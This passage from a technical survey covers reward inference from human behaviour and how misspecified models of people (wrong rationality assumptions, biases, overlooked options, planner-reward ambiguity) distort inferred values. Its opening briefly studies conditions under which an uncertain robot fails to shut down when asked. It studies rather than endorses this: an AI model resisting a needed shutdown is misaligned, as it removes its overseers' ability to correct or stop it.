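Earlier theorems showed that such a robot does at least as well as one that simply obeys, but they don't apply here because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot of this kind would shut down when it should. For example, the robot's observations must reveal the human's values with certainty, and the human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. According to the paper, the conditions hold only in restricted circumstances.

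Testing the model first is a natural precaution, though it can miss errors. Carey discusses a proposal in which the robot follows orders for a trial period and defers to the human permanently if its model predicted those orders badly. But the robot's software might treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot would then see the human choose that action every time, score its predictions as perfect, and afterwards carry out the bad version. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough to verify and should work even when the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all wrong.

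### Broader priors and what they cost

The arithmetic above is a reason to give some probability to every reward that might be true. If the observer of the muddy walk had used a density over all penalties from 0 to 10, the posterior would have settled near 2. Deciding how broad the prior should be is harder with many parameters. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study this question for an agent that receives two conflicting reward functions. Their criteria also apply to the problem Carey raised, though they did not write the paper as a reply.

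In one example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Inferring her reward from her words and inferring it from her actions will both give confident answers, at least one of which is wrong. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives a poor compromise. For instance, if one source estimates the cost of mud at 0 and another at 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the product is centred on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which nearly rules out both 0 and 3.

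Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the combined distribution to meet four requirements:

- It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source has a few wrong weights.
- It should include all intermediate trade-offs. Suppose Alice's flights cost $1, $2, $6 or $9 and take 9, 5, 2 or 1 hours. One source implies that she wants the cheapest and the other that she wants the shortest, so an assistant should consider all four possible and ask her.
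- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- The behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally probable.

The first and third requirements conflict. In a small simulated kitchen, one source gives cake a reward of 3 and toast 0, the other gives cake 0 and toast 3, and both give pasta 1. Cake and toast both need dough, while pasta needs plain flour. An agent that follows the first requirement must allow that cake and toast might both be worth 0, so it does not turn the flour into dough. An agent that follows the third requirement makes dough, because neither source's rewards would lead it to make pasta. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven ways of combining rewards, and those that met the first requirement met at most a weak version of the third.

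The main proposal, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, mixes behaviour instead of weights. It simulates some walks by an agent with the first reward and some by an agent with the second, infers a single reward from the mixture, and repeats this with different proportions. Acting on any reward in the resulting distribution is provably never worse than acting on the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is weak if both sources are bad, and the method leaves out many combinations that the first requirement would include.

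A very broad prior can also make the agent useless. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that a system that is too uncertain about the reward can underperform, so designers have to weigh performance against confidence that they can shut it down.

### How far an error in the behaviour model can spread

A wrong behaviour model distorts the likelihood, so widening the prior doesn't remove the error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct behaviour model gives a nearly correct reward. They study the most likely reward parameters instead of a full posterior, but the posterior concentrates on the same values when there is plenty of data and the prior covers the relevant range.

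Their negative theorem applies to processes with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, yet the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible within Θ. Every observed action is also the demonstrator's most probable choice.

The construction makes the demonstrator strongly favour tiny intervals around the observed actions. For example, suppose an action can be any number between 0 and 1, and a demonstrator whose parameter is near 0 greatly overrates a sliver of actions next to 1. An observer who sees an action of 1 infers a parameter near 1. The sliver can be so narrow that the demonstrator's overall distribution hardly changes, even though the density at the observed action is very high.

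This doesn't work directly in a finite process, because single actions have probabilities instead of densities. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 2, a walker who doesn't mind mud goes round it 16.5% of the time. To make going round this walker's most probable choice, we would have to raise that to at least 50%. The walker's behaviour would then have a KL divergence of at least 0.30 from the model, so it couldn't be arbitrarily close to it.

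Hong and colleagues' positive theorem needs two assumptions. The data must single out one best value of the parameters, and the policies must be strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Then

E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D,

where θ* is the true parameter, θ̂ the inferred one, and D the average KL divergence between the true and the assumed action probabilities, over the states the agent visits. The bound is linear in D for the squared error, so D has to fall to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself.

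The last step of the printed proof treats an average over the agent's real actions as a KL divergence, which it generally isn't. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let K(θ) be the average divergence of the model's predictions at θ from the true behaviour. The inferred θ̂ minimises K, and the curvature of K is at least c, so K(θ*) − K(θ̂) is at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². Since K(θ*) is D and K(θ̂) can't be negative, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is at most 2D/c. Only the assumed model has to be log-concave.

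We can apply the bound to the muddy map. Suppose the mud cost is 1 and the walker's discount factor is 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.9. The observer infers a cost of 1.08, and D is about 0.003. If the observer considers costs from 0 to 3, c is 0.071 and the error is at most 0.28, which is a useful bound. If the range is 0 to 10, c drops to 0.00000025, because the walker almost never enters the mud at high costs and the curve is nearly flat there. The bound on the error is then larger than the whole range.

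Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D itself when the agent has a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the transitions. Both limits are proportional to the size of the mistake, but they are very loose. For the walker above, the limit on D is 89, about thirty thousand times the actual value.

Log-concavity roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it doesn't become attractive again at higher values. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample to this natural-sounding condition on a 3 by 3 grid, where going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

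The experiments tested whether ordinary biases cause the bad case. On three 8 by 4 grids, an agent could head for a distant goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a nearer place with a reward of 1, and 30% of its moves went astray. The observer considered 64 possible values between 1 and 4 for the goal's reward. Some simulated agents underestimated the risk of going astray, and others discounted the future too heavily. In a video game about landing a spacecraft, the observer used 10,000 recorded steps to infer which of 32 possible positions the landing pad was in. In both settings, the squared error in the reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the policies.

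They also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position became more accurate as the observer's model of the player shifted from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The result is encouraging, but each experiment involved only one unknown number, on a scale the experimenters had fixed.

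### Exactly which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate criticise squared distance as a measure of error. Doubling a reward function puts it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, and two reward functions with tiny values can be close together yet rank all policies in opposite orders. They ask when the inferred reward is guaranteed to rank policies in the same order as the true reward.

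An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent can be wrong about β, but nothing else, and still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. Two rewards rank all policies alike only if we can turn one into the other by rescaling, potential shaping and redistribution. Of these, only rescaling affects Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and it has the same effect as changing β. The error in β may differ from one reward function to another. The maximum-entropy model tolerates an error only in the weight on its entropy bonus. A model in which the agent picks among its optimal actions with equal probability tolerates no error.

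An observer who needs only the optimal actions can relax the requirement. Under a Boltzmann-rational model, the inferred best action in each state is the one the agent takes most often there. The observer will therefore infer the optimal actions correctly if, in each state, the agent takes the optimal action more often than any other, however irregular its mistakes are.

Skalse and Abate also allow small errors, measured on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier. They first reduce each reward function to a standard form by removing shaping and redistribution. A Boltzmann-rational model then keeps the error below ε if and only if the agent behaves as if its standard reward had shifted by at most about 2ε times its length, apart from rescaling. For an error of 0.1, the permitted shift is 19.9% of that length. This condition is hard to check because it describes the agent's mistakes in terms of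 the reward functions that would produce the same behaviour.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for each of the standard models, an agent's policy can be close to the model's prediction and still fail to meet the condition. This is easiest to see when the agent is almost indifferent between its options. If all rewards on the muddy map were a hundred times smaller, a walker with a mud penalty in the original ratio of 1 to 10 would go round the mud on 50.05% of walks, and a walker who doesn't mind mud would do so on 49.60%. A change of less than half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference between the routes.

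*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that exact agreement on the optimal policies fails when the discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong, but presumed that nearly correct values would give a similar reward. The later theorem described above shows that this is not guaranteed, since even slight errors can leave the inferred reward no closer to the true one than an unrelated reward would be.

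These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case among all reward functions, including rewards near zero and rewards with huge values that cancel out, whereas Hong and colleagues consider the error in a few parameters that the data determine. Restricting the rewards to a family with few parameters may rule out the worst cases, but only if the true reward belongs to that family.

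### Systematic mistakes

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a walker looks only two steps ahead. The short way, through the mud, reaches Goal within two steps and is worth 8.1 − 0.9θ, where θ is the mud penalty. The long way takes more than two steps, so to this walker it seems to be worth 0. The walker therefore goes through the mud unless the penalty exceeds 9, and an observer who assumes full foresight concludes that mud hardly matters. With a true penalty of 3, equal prior probabilities for penalties of 0, 1 and 3, and β = 2, seeing two walks through the mud reduces the observer's probability for the true penalty from 0.333 to 0.0006, so the observer would have done better to ignore the walks.

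*Human irrationality* studies such biases systematically by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time.

| Bias | Change to the Bellman equation |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Raises every transition probability to a power n and rescales |
| Optimism | Multiplies each transition probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescales |
| Loss aversion | Replaces a gain r by log(1 + r) and a loss of size r by −c log(1 + r) |
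| Attention to peaks | Puts a maximum in place of the sum of present reward and future value |
| Short-sightedness | Lowers the discount factor or stops after h steps |

Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated agents with these biases in 20 random Markov decision processes, each with ten states and two actions, with 64 possible reward functions. They ran exact Bayesian inference and scored it by the average of −log p, where p is the posterior probability of the true reward.

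When the observer knew the bias, every type of bias except loss aversion had a setting that made inference more accurate than with a perfectly rational agent. After 30 observed steps, strong optimism gave the best results. Biased agents can reveal more because they act differently under rewards that would all lead a rational agent to act the same way. For example, the short-sighted walker's route shows whether the mud penalty is above or below 9, while a rational walker goes round in both cases.

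The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, where a guess without any data scores 1.386 and lower scores are better. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four rewards, so the observer learned practically nothing and scored 1.383. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the observer's score improved to 0.690.

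The benefit depends on knowing the bias. Observers who wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rationality did far worse, and this loss was much larger than the differences between the biases. An approximate model often recovered much of the loss. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than those who assumed Boltzmann-rationality, as did observers who modelled a short planning horizon as a low discount factor or vice versa. All these agents were simulated and had one bias each, whereas people combine several, some still undiscovered.

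### Options the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging keeps the shopper from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper prefers bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

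Freedman, Shah and Dragan sort such errors by how the robot's list differs from the person's real options and by whether the best option across both lists was open to the person. They drew random lists of possible demonstrations on four 20 by 20 grids and measured regret, the return lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. Negative regret means the error helped.

| Robot's list | Best option open to the person? | Average regret |
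|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Partly different | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no harm. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with high regret, the worst being 24.7. These occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a person can only choose between two long routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and safer, the robot infers that the person prefers long routes and lava.

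The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns every loss into an equal gain, provided the person would make the same choice from either list. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is therefore zero.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, because this makes the harmless classes more likely. A long list that includes all of the person's real options normally also contains something worse than the person's choice, which stops the robot from inferring the opposite of the truth. This protection fails when the person had only one option, as when a landslide forces the walker through the mud and the observer's longer list contains only that route and a better one. Random lists are also weak evidence of how often real people overlook options. In one test with a realistic bias, the person considered only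 routes that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.666.

### The planner and the reward

One could try to infer both the behaviour model and the reward from the data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour can't determine both, even if we prefer simple explanations.

The argument starts by describing a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer is generously assumed to know the person's complete policy π, so further observation would add no information. A pair explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

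Every reward function R belongs to some planner-reward pair that explains the behaviour, because we can combine R with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy π. The table shows four explanations of a walker who always goes round the mud.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises return | 10 at Goal, −3 in Mud |
| Minimises return | −10 at Goal, 3 in Mud |
| Always goes round, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
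| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else |

A second map can reduce the ambiguity that remains under a correct behaviour model, but here it only lengthens the policy that each pair has to reproduce. The possible loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, if an agent doesn't know the reward, any policy it follows will have at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward function.

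Statisticians usually resolve this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can compute π by running the planner from the simplest pair that explains the behaviour on that pair's reward, then build the third or fourth pair in the table with a few more lines. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. Similarly, a few extra symbols turn any pair (p, R) into one with the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign again, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

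So far the argument shows only that the intended pair has rivals of about equal complexity. To show that the rivals are more probable, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further premise that the pair we would call reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. They conjecture this and support it with examples. A reasonable pair has to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers sway the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the same person may change their mind about what was rational. If these judgements add information that π doesn't contain, the intended pair needs a longer program. Under a standard simplicity prior, each additional bit halves the pair's probability, so 100 bits would reduce it by a factor of about 10^30.

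The conjecture is the easiest step to doubt. A person's policy across all possible situations is enormous, and the shortest description of it may well be an account of what the person wants and how they think. The intended pair would then be close to the minimum complexity. But other pairs, including its own negative, would be about equally simple, and which one came out simplest could depend on the choice of programming language.

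### Ways to separate the planner from the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These assumptions state what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative. The Boltzmann model is a strong normative assumption.

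Weaker assumptions are enough to remove the strange explanations in the table. If we assume that a walker does better than chance by their own standards, we exclude the planner that minimises return and the one that ignores the reward. If we also assume that the reward depends only on the state, we exclude a reward for whatever the walker does. This leaves a fully rational walker who dislikes mud, but also walkers with various biases, and we need further assumptions to choose among them. Hong and colleagues report that earlier researchers tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

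Other evidence can help, such as what people say, how they correct a robot and how they have arranged their homes. But each of these is also behaviour and needs its own model. For example, Alice may say that she wants toast when she only wants to impress her friends. Using several sources helps because their errors may differ. If the sources conflict, the observer can tell that some model is wrong and has a reason to fall back on a broader distribution, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose.

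A joint prior over the reward and the agent's beliefs explicitly represents mistakes caused by false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* uses such a prior and also includes biases about time. Suppose a walker goes through the mud on Monday. The penalty for mud is 0 or 3 with equal probability, β is 2, and we allow a 10% chance that the walker wrongly believes the long way is closed. On Tuesday the walker passes a sign saying that the long way is open, and takes it.

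| Observer | Cost of 3, after Monday | Cost of 3, after Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the walker always knew | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Allows for a false belief | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The second observer can explain the change as the correction of a mistake, while the first has to treat one of the two walks as a random error. The 10% figure is a prior, and the observer can't tell from the two walks whether it is right, but could check it separately, for instance by asking other walkers on Monday whether they think the long way is open.
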